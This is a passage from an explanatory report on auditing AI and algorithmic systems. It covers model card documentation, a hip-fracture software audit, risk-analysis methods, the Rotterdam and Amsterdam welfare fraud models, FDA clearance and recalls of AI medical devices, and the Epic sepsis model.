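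All this depends on what people write in the documentation. Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 60% of 55,280 models there had no model card. In a sample of 378 cards, more than half described the model, its training data and its intended use, but few dealt with ethics or gave warnings. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found a similar pattern in 32,111 cards. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently, and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often.

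*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 450,000 model cards from July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from other cards word for word. Only 2,672 cards (about 0.6% of the total) had original risk sections. Copying is sometimes reasonable, because many models are slight variations on an existing one and share its risks, but a copied section doesn't cover any risks introduced by the new developer's changes.

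Datasheets have a similar weakness. Rao and colleagues cite an analysis which found that they usually describe the data fully but include very little about appropriate uses. That is a serious gap for an auditor, because a dataset's suitability depends on its intended use.

Companies' internal records are not necessarily as poor. Anyone can put a model on Hugging Face, including students and hobbyists, and no auditor makes them finish the card. According to Rao and colleagues' account of the earlier analysis, 39 of the 100 most downloaded models had a section on risks and limitations, compared with 17% of all the cards. These figures reflect voluntary documentation, so if anything, they support giving an auditor the power to hold up a review until the documents are complete.

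A complete model card can still be misleading. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and the performance others got. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes interviews with developers who were selective about the ethical issues they wrote down. An auditor who only ticks documents off a checklist would miss both problems.

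Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG to make better risk sections easier to write. The software searches the 2,672 original risk sections and 649 reports of real incidents, then drafts a section that covers the model and its likely uses. The researchers asked 50 developers to make the case for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. In a second study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between two models for a task. With RiskRAG they gave better arguments and decided more cautiously.

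These results concern preferences and reasoning in an experiment, so they don't show that better cards prevent harm. They do suggest a useful link between earlier and later audits, because RiskRAG turns incident reports about systems already in use into warnings for developers who have not yet made the same mistake.

Developers may also benefit from documenting their work. For *What's documented in AI?*, researchers added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. A detailed card may attract users, although a frank account of a model's faults could deter them.

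### A trial on software that reads hip X-rays

Both of Company X's clients are invented, so the 2020 paper can show how an audit would proceed, but not whether it would find a real fault. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tried a modified version of the method on software that detects hip fractures in X-rays, before testing the software in a clinic.

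The software was trained on 45,786 images taken at the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 new images from the same hospital, half of them with fractures, it found 95.5% of the fractures (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 99.5% of the other hips (its specificity). It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. Given a random fractured hip and a random unfractured one, the software gives the fractured hip a higher score 99.4% of the time. The equivalent figure for five radiologists was 96.9%.

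The researchers then tested the software on 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California. It still ranked them well, scoring 98.0%, but its sensitivity fell to 75% because it missed ten of the 40 fractures.

The threshold for reporting a fracture explains this result. The software gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture if the score is above 0.62. Oakden-Rayner (2022), in a doctoral thesis that includes the study, explains that the team chose this value using Adelaide images, to match the sensitivity of the best human reader. Fractures in the Stanford images still tended to score higher than healthy hips, but a quarter of them did not reach 0.62. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.0001, sensitivity rose to 97.4% and specificity fell from 100% to 87.8%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the original threshold would have made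 the software unusable at the new hospital, and that each hospital would need to find its own threshold.

The researchers ran this test on outside data alongside the audit. It was an ordinary test that a developer could run without adopting SMACTR. For the audit, the researchers defined the software's intended use, mapped where it would fit into patient care and carried out an FMEA. Liu and colleagues report scoring severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 meant several times a day. They left out detection because hospital staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures, so the scores would have been nearly the same.

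Next they broke down the results by age, sex and type of fracture, using types that a radiologist had defined in advance. Nothing looked clearly wrong. Then a radiologist reviewed all the software's mistakes and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team went back to the 400 images and found six hips with severe deformities or signs of Paget's disease, which disrupts the structure of bone. The software had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

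With only six cases, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%, even if they were a fair sample of such patients. The estimate may also be too high, since the radiologist noticed the group because of its errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat the result as something to investigate further. They suggest monitoring these cases, and excluding patients with deformed hips from the software's intended use if the fault proves real.

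The trial is good evidence that a careful examination before deployment can find faults that a high overall score conceals, without a patient first receiving a wrong diagnosis. It is weaker evidence for SMACTR in particular, because it did not compare SMACTR with a simpler review. A radiologist who read through the errors might have noticed the abnormal bones without any of the earlier stages. Oakden-Rayner and Gale, who carried out the experiments, had also helped to develop the software, so the study did not have the separation between builders and auditors that Raji and colleagues wanted.

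### Harms that nobody thinks to list

Someone discovered the abnormal bones only by looking at actual mistakes. An analysis that starts from a list of possible failures depends on what its writers can imagine, and practitioners know this. In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about how they handle the social and ethical risks of machine learning. One research scientist wondered how to find risks "that I just am currently unaware of". Another said that people often can't tell whether a future harm is 10% or 90% likely, which makes it hard to give an honest score for occurrence.

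The practitioners' first impressions of FMEA were mostly favourable, though they had not tried it on their own systems for the study. They liked having ordered steps, and some already used similar exercises. But they noticed that FMEA barely covers how people will use a system. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* makes the related criticism that FMEA can't detect complex ethical failures of a whole system because it works upwards from individual parts.

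For example, suppose the child abuse tool gives a family a low score, and a busy caseworker takes this as a reason not to visit. A child then gets no help, even though the model may be as accurate as its developers promised and the caseworker may be following normal practice.

Rismani and colleagues also asked about a method better suited to such cases, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid, such as the death of a child. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each person or machine receives. For every action in the diagram, they ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed. If the missing action were a caseworker's visit, they would look for what could cause it, including a low score. The practitioners saw the method's value but expected it to take more training and more cooperation between teams.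 Some also thought any diagram would oversimplify the social setting.

Raji and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They want auditors to add "what if" questions to the formal risk analysis, consult people from outside the team, and study how similar products have gone wrong. They warn that designers have an idealised picture of a system and that users may use it quite differently. They also want the FMEA updated after adversarial tests, which can continue once the product is on sale. These measures should improve the list but can't make it complete, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that some problems may become apparent only after release. They also mention the criticism that risk-based governance failed to anticipate the 2008 financial crisis, even though the finance industry has a long tradition of auditing.

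The difficulty is greatest for general-purpose systems. SMACTR starts with a system's intended use, which is very narrow for the photo booth. But people use a large language model for legal advice, companionship, programming and thousands of other things. The practitioners doubted that either FMEA or STPA would work for a system with no defined application or a great many. Auditing each product built on the model is a partial answer, although the model's developer may never learn of them all.

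*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) updates FMEA for newer systems. It covers planning and action errors by AI agents, communication failures between agents working together, and organisational causes such as unclear rules about whom to alert when something goes wrong. For each kind of failure, engineers record the likely causes, the signs that would reveal it and the available controls. The signs are particularly useful because engineers can monitor for them after release. A longer list of categories can prompt analysts, but they still have to think of the particular failures themselves.

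### Auditors who work for the developer

Even a complete list prevents no harm if the company ignores it. Internal auditors share their employer's interests, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become a way to protect the company's reputation. They propose a fixed and openly described procedure as part of the solution. They cite surveys of tax auditing in which a settled method was one of the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results. An auditor who has to complete a known set of documents also finds it harder to quietly leave out an awkward finding.

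A fixed procedure has less effect on the decisions made before and after the audit. In the example, Company X writes the principles its auditors judge it by. The paper doesn't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, so managers could pick the safe ones. Managers also make the final decision about the launch.

The practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed described experiencing these pressures. When ethics reviews were optional, only some teams took part. The people who assessed a system did not always have the power to change it. Product teams often wanted to launch, and their managers did not reward them for finding reasons to wait. One ethics analyst said the job was "not revenue generating work". Everyone in the study worked on these risks in some way, so it lacks the product teams' perspective. But Rismani and colleagues also summarise a study by Martelaro and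 colleagues, who interviewed eight practitioners and likewise found that a lack of incentives and the pace of the industry hindered hazard analysis.

Raji and colleagues reply that internal audits have helped to control risk in aviation, finance and pharmaceuticals, but add that these audits are only one of several checks those industries require. This limits the comparison with AI, because an AI developer without the legal duties of a medical device maker can keep an unfavourable audit secret or stop doing audits.

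Internal audits can also produce evidence for outsiders, which Raji and colleagues see as one of the main benefits. An external auditor who receives the model cards, test results and design history file has far more to work with than Buolamwini and Gebru had. But the company must hand over the documents and have written them honestly. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, describe the same tension in tests of self-driving cars, where the operator has the fullest data but also an interest in the result. They recommend independent replication where feasible.

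Company X would face this conflict over the child abuse tool. If its auditors recommended cancelling the project, the company would presumably lose the client's fee. The example ends before the managers have to decide whether to cancel.

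## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

In November 2023, after a trial on real applicants, Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for staff to investigate. Rotterdam had used a model for a similar purpose on people already receiving benefits for about four years, and stopped only after a critical audit.

Dutch officials had good reason to worry about such models. In 2019 it became known that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by MIT Technology Review, the investigative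 newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the scandal and gives the fullest account of what happened in Amsterdam.

### How Rotterdam's model ranked people

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a model from the consulting firm Accenture to decide whom to investigate, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 pieces of information to give each recipient a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and considered the top tenth for investigation. They selected about 1,000 people a year on average, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

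The score came from 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. The inputs included age, sex, command of Dutch and the length of a person's last relationship, and 54 of them were caseworkers' subjective judgements. For caseworkers' comments, the model received only a 1 if there was any comment and a 0 if there was none, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

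The magazine WIRED and Lighthouse Reports later obtained the model and ran it. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) starts with a typical 30-year-old man at place 16,815 of 30,000, where a higher number means more suspicion. Changing his sex to female adds 4,542 places. Two children add 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship adds 3,267, and trouble paying bills adds 1,959. The resulting single mother is at place 28,717, inside the top tenth, which starts at 27,000. Without the trouble paying bills, she would be at 26,758, just outside the top tenth.

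The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations, about half of which had found a breach of the rules. The city had investigated some people at random and others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a category it was checking that year, such as all men in one postcode. If neighbours report single mothers more often than other people, single mothers will be over-represented among the proven cases even if they break the rules no more often than anyone else. Some groups were also nearly absent from the data. It included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have matched their share of recipients, yet being young raised scores more than any other attribute.

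### The audit of 2021

The city's own audit body, the Court of Audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") in April 2021. The auditors found that Rotterdam had no complete list of its algorithms, nobody with overall responsibility for them and no guidelines for evaluating them. They could not trace how the city had settled ethical questions about the welfare model, and people called in for a check could not properly find out what part the model had played. The auditors also warned that an input such as low literacy could act as a proxy for something the model was not supposed to use, and so produce biased results. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

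In a letter to the city council dated 19 April 2021, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked Rotterdam to stop profiling people until it was clear whether this could be done lawfully. The city suspended the model late that year. If the model kept selecting people at its average rate until then, the delay of about seven months led to roughly 600 more investigations.

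The Court of Audit had identified a risk of bias, but the city already had its own measurements. The model's code included a test for whether it flagged some groups more than others. Rotterdam never ran that test, but its director of income said the city ran similar tests and found some groups over-represented among the people with the highest scores. The city removed some proxies and kept using the model. In 2021 a city councillor still insisted there was "no bias in both the input and output". Better testing alone would not have protected recipients, because nobody had decided in advance how large a disparity would require the city to stop.

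Poor records made this harder for outsiders to see. Rotterdam told the national government that it critically examined whether its variables were useful and non-discriminatory. But the audit had found that the city needed to document these checks better, which the government acknowledged in a reply to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The design history file that Raji and colleagues proposed would have shown which variables the city had questioned and why it had kept them.

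### What journalists found two years later

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 requests for information to authorities in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The city handed over the working model when it faced possible court action. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials also sent the reporters key information by accident.

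The journalists scored about 12,700 real recipients from the training data. People who had not met the Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be rated high-risk as those who had, and parents were slightly more than twice as likely as people without children. By some measures in the city's evaluations, the model did little better than random selection, which would have spread the investigations evenly.

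These figures show whom the model flagged, but not how often it was wrong about each group, because Rotterdam declined to release investigation outcomes for each group. A group that was flagged more often might also have broken the rules more often, but the flaws in the training data make that a poor starting assumption.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model more than a year before the journalists published their investigation in March 2023. The audit is therefore a more likely cause of the suspension than the investigation, which the 2025 account credits. The investigation measured disparities that the auditors had described only as a risk, and made them known to other cities.

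### The people Rotterdam had already investigated

The model made about 1,000 selections a year, which led to roughly 4,000 investigations in total, some of them of the same people. Nobody has published a count of how many of those investigated had done nothing wrong, how many lost money or how many received compensation. Rotterdam also continued to choose people by random selection and category checks, so even a complete list of wrongful investigations would not show which ones the model had caused.

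Most of the evidence of harm comes from individual cases. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED interviewed Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the model ranked as high risk. The city investigated her repeatedly. She had done nothing wrong, but she said her mental and physical health suffered. Investigators went through one Rotterdam mother's laundry, counted her toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint. People under suspicion could ask for their score and rank, but they could not interpret either until the journalists analysed the model.

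### Smart Check's design

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, with the childcare scandal in mind. Caseworkers normally decided which welfare applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped Smart Check could flag fewer people and be right more often. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

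Amsterdam's model had 15 inputs, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. It left out sex, nationality and age, and its designers avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators. But the model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, and, as in Rotterdam, it could still learn the prejudices of the people who had chosen and judged those cases.

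Amsterdam then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four common measures of fairness.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
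| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, where it looks biased against Dutch applicants. The city chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

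Improving that measure can make another one worse. In the table, the model correctly flags 35.36% of the non-Dutch group and 20.88% of the Dutch group. Suppose engineers bring the false positive share to 15% in both groups without changing the correct flags. The false discovery rate becomes 15 ÷ 50.36, or about 30%, for non-Dutch applicants and 15 ÷ 35.88, or about 42%, for Dutch ones. The gap in false discovery rates grows from 6 points to 12, so an auditor using that measure would say the correction had made the model less fair.

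### The first tests and the correction

In May 2022 Amsterdam reported the results of running the model on about eleven months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

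The team tried to correct the model by reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Suppose past investigators had found 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones worth investigating. To bring both rates to 50 in 100, engineers would give a weight of 0.83 to the non-Western cases worth investigating and 1.25 to the other non-Western cases. The corresponding weights for Western cases would be 1.11 and 0.91. Training on the weighted data should make the model less likely to flag people for traits associated with a non-Western nationality.

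This gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share in the city's tests, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team did not try to correct other disparities, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had widened.

### Objections before the pilot

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, first discussed Smart Check in late 2021. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that processing everyone's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the experiment.

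Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave a model unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas. Testers can always divide people into smaller groups, but the smaller the group, the harder it is to measure its error rate. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. City councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month it was due to start.

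In their foresight analysis, more than a year before the pilot, the critics correctly warned that the model might discriminate, but they could not say which groups it would harm. The pilot's results surprised the people who had focused on migrants.

### What happened on real applications

A pilot uses a system on a limited number of real people for a limited time while someone measures the results. Examining a pilot is an example of what Birhane and colleagues call an *in media res* audit. Lighthouse Reports says the Smart Check pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city says it started in April. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

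The bias had changed direction. Smart Check was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the old process, although it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating.

The training data explain part of this. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that deserve investigation and 30% of those that don't. If half of all applications deserve investigation, 70% of the flags are correct. If only 7% do, the same model flags about a third of all applications, and only about 15% of the flags are correct. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily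 have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, but the labels may have contributed, since the city admitted that its staff judged subjectively what was worth investigating.

The city's evaluation was more favorable. Its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to its knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. The resulting figures depend on trusting the city, which also failed to reproduce some of its own results exactly. But Lighthouse Reports says its findings largely match the city's unpublished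 reports, and the city had little reason to invent figures that made its own project look worse.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the bias, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for measuring it. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the model were unbiased. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, a gap at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in thirty. The city would need about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing. At 1,600 applications every three months, that would have provided about enough, but it would also have exposed four times as many people to a model that might be discriminating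 against them.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. The city had set the condition that it must be able to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, and no small pilot can do that. The condition made the pilot easy to stop, because officials didn't have to prove that the model was biased. The city council agreed in April 2024. Amsterdam estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

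### How much the pilot prevented

The city had planned to screen every applicant with the model for years, but the pilot ended before that screening began. The pilot revealed a fault that the written assessments and the tests on past applications had missed. But it also harmed applicants. An investigation can involve requests for bank records or an unannounced home visit, and it can delay money that the person needs. Staff reviewed each flagged application before starting a full investigation, which presumably spared some people an investigation. Caseworkers would also have wrongly flagged some of these applicants without Smart Check, so only the additional investigations count as harm from the pilot.

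Amsterdam could probably have learned some of this before running a live pilot. Its first test had found bias against migrants without affecting anyone's application. The city could have repeated that test with the corrected model on new applications, and started a live pilot only if the results held up. Such a test would not reveal everything, because a re-examination without consequences may find less than a real investigation.

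The live pilot may also have lacked a good comparison. Lighthouse Reports' technical description says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, but its joint account with MIT Technology Review says a human reviewed each application at the same time. If the technical description is correct, the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications, only with earlier figures, and a change in who was applying could explain part of the difference.

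The two cities differed in too many ways for a comparison to show the value of pilots. Rotterdam's model scored existing recipients and had 21 times as many inputs, including several that Amsterdam had deliberately excluded. Rotterdam had also seen signs of bias and continued, so it might have ignored bad results from a pilot. Amsterdam's officials were working after a scandal that had brought down a government. Groot Wassink later told the council that if a pilot had shown enormous bias, other parties "would have rightly criticized me". This is fairly direct evidence that the prospect of public criticism can make an official more careful.

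Investigations of systems that had already harmed people elsewhere also helped Amsterdam decide what to test for. "We've learned from the things that happened before us," said Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. The childcare scandal became public in the year that work on Smart Check began, and Amsterdam had once used a crude scorecard that counted sex, neighbourhood and parenthood as risks. Rotterdam's audit appeared in 2021, too late to inform Smart Check's first design but before its bias tests.

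### Whether cities should build such models at all

De Zwart considered the pilot's failure almost irrelevant. He questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, and suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International and some recipients also oppose any use of AI in welfare decisions. Neither lower error rates nor a right to challenge the result would resolve this objection. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in AI only slightly.

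The city's defenders compared the model with the people it would have replaced. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why AI should have to meet a higher standard than humans. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, answered part of this by saying that the council had always said the existing system discriminated too. The comparison is a good reason not to be complacent about caseworkers, but it supports a model only if the model does better, and on Lighthouse Reports' figures Smart Check did not.

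Officials also worried about a general ban on algorithms. In October 2023, a few weeks before the city stopped Smart Check, the municipality acknowledged the risk of bias but defended algorithms for uses such as checking parking payments and spotting debt problems early (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Bodaar, who had supported Smart Check, later ruled out any use of AI to evaluate welfare applicants.

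Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, takes a middle position. It accepts profiling welfare recipients under strict conditions, and lists variables that a model should not use, including sex, postcode, low literacy, number of children and assertiveness. Rotterdam's model used several of these.

Amsterdam has since turned to its human process. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because every human has it. He also announced a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often different groups actually make errors, information the training data in both cities lacked.

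### Rules and records since then

Rotterdam responded to its audit with new rules. Its July 2021 plan included hiring an algorithm expert and setting up an advisory board (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2021). The Court of Audit's second examination was considerably milder than the one in 2021, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI*.

Amsterdam's public record of Smart Check is less satisfactory. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judges applications better than staff do. Those findings predate the pilot and do not explain why the city stopped using the model.

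A December 2025 report on Utrecht, summarised in Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), found that staff applied internal guidelines inconsistently and mostly failed to follow up or monitor the risks of algorithms. It recommended making the city's ethics assessments less optional. Ossewaarde (2026) argues in *How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* that the lesson of the childcare scandal is that public administrations should put democratic values and the accountability of officials ahead of efficiency when they introduce AI.

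## AI medical devices reviewed before sale and recalled afterwards

The Dutch cities largely decided for themselves how to examine their welfare models, but a company that wants to sell a medical device in the United States must first get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the device poses little risk. This requirement applies to much of the AI software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. The company runs the tests and FDA staff review the results. Managers can overrule their company's internal auditors, but they can't overrule the FDA's reviewers.

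### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Nearly all AI devices take a route called 510(k), after a section of US law. The company names an earlier device already legally on sale (the predicate) and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. FDA staff check that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences don't raise different questions about safety and effectiveness. For example, a company with new software for finding lung tumours might run it on stored scans to compare it with an older tumour finder.

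The company does not have to test the device prospectively, by collecting new results from patients as they receive care. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that many AI devices therefore enter the market with limited or no clinical evaluation. A new kind of device with no predicate can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. Both routes require the company to show directly that the device is safe and effective.

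Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up over a chain of clearances. As a hypothetical example, suppose FDA staff accepted any tumour finder that found at most two percentage points fewer tumours than its predicate. If the first device found 95% of tumours, the sixth could find only 85%. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) describes a similar problem with evidence. Many predicates never had rigorous clinical validation, so a new device can inherit this lack of evidence. Radiology accounts for 78% of the 1,357 devices, and the overwhelming majority have no linked prospective study of whether patients do better.

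### How many devices companies recalled

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a product already on sale. Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%). Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total, of which 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. That is roughly double the rate that earlier research had reported for all 510(k) devices. The most common problem was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, which accounted for 109 recalls.

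Almost 97% of the AI devices were not recalled in their first year, so this does not mean that nearly half of AI devices fail in that time.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers. The published percentages do follow from the published counts, and another research group got broadly similar results. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) counted 43 recalled devices among 903 (4.8%), with a median of 1.2 years between authorisation and recall. Their data ended about three months earlier than the first group's, and the two groups may have matched devices to recalls differently.

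If a fault was there from the start, a delay of 1.2 years would expose patients to it for that long. Correction can take even longer. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. An open recall may already have reached most of the affected devices. Neither group counted injured patients, so the figures measure how often companies had to correct a device, but not how much harm it did.

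### Why missing validation may not explain the recalls

Lee and colleagues also checked whether each device's public FDA summary reported any clinical validation, either on past patient data or in a prospective trial. Devices whose summaries reported none had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if companies recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would have recalled about 10% of the others.

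Companies did not choose at random which devices to validate, so validated and unvalidated devices may differ in other ways. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a company was publicly traded, the device's medical specialty, and whether it was cleared before 2020. They did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a popular product. A careful company may also recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. Some companies may have validated a device without the public summary mentioning it.

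Whether a device includes hardware could matter even more for recalls than whether it had a clinical study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Companies had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. They had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one.

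Hardware could produce that second gap even if clinical studies prevented nothing. Suppose 60% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 10% of those with one. The expected recall rates would be

without a study: 0.6 × 12.1% + 0.4 × 2.1% ≈ 8.1%

with a study: 0.1 × 12.1% + 0.9 × 2.1% ≈ 3.1%

These are close to the real figures. The 60% and 10% are invented, but they show how much a difference in hardware could mislead someone who looked only at validation.

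The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and many other factors. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped almost completely.

This analysis may understate the effect of poor validation on recalls. Its statistical method pulls weak associations towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices but can hide a real effect. It also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after sale. If poor validation leads to such problems, and they lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect of poor validation from the estimate.

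Validation probably would have prevented some recalls, because it should find faults such as wrong diagnoses and measurements. But companies recalled 13 devices that had clinical studies, and a test of diagnostic accuracy is unlikely to reveal a loose part. The FDA could get better evidence by requiring validation for some types of device before others and comparing their later recalls.

### A sepsis model that hospitals adopted without FDA review

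Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients likely to develop the condition. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which the FDA had not reviewed.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues, tested a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers compared the scores with later evidence of sepsis, which they found in 2,552 stays.

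At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 1,709 of these sepsis cases, or 67%. It generated alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and only 843 of them, about one in eight, had sepsis. The model did better than chance, since it caught 33% of the sepsis cases and random alerts for 18% of patients would have caught about 18%. But to find those 843 cases, the hospital would also have had to check 6,128 patients who did not have sepsis.

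Most of the correct alerts were also for patients whose doctors had already acted. Only 183 alerts, or one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic reported scores of 76% to 83% for how well the model ranked patients by risk in its own information sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The Michigan figure was 63%. On the same measure, random guessing would score 50%, and the hip fracture software scored 99.4% in Adelaide.

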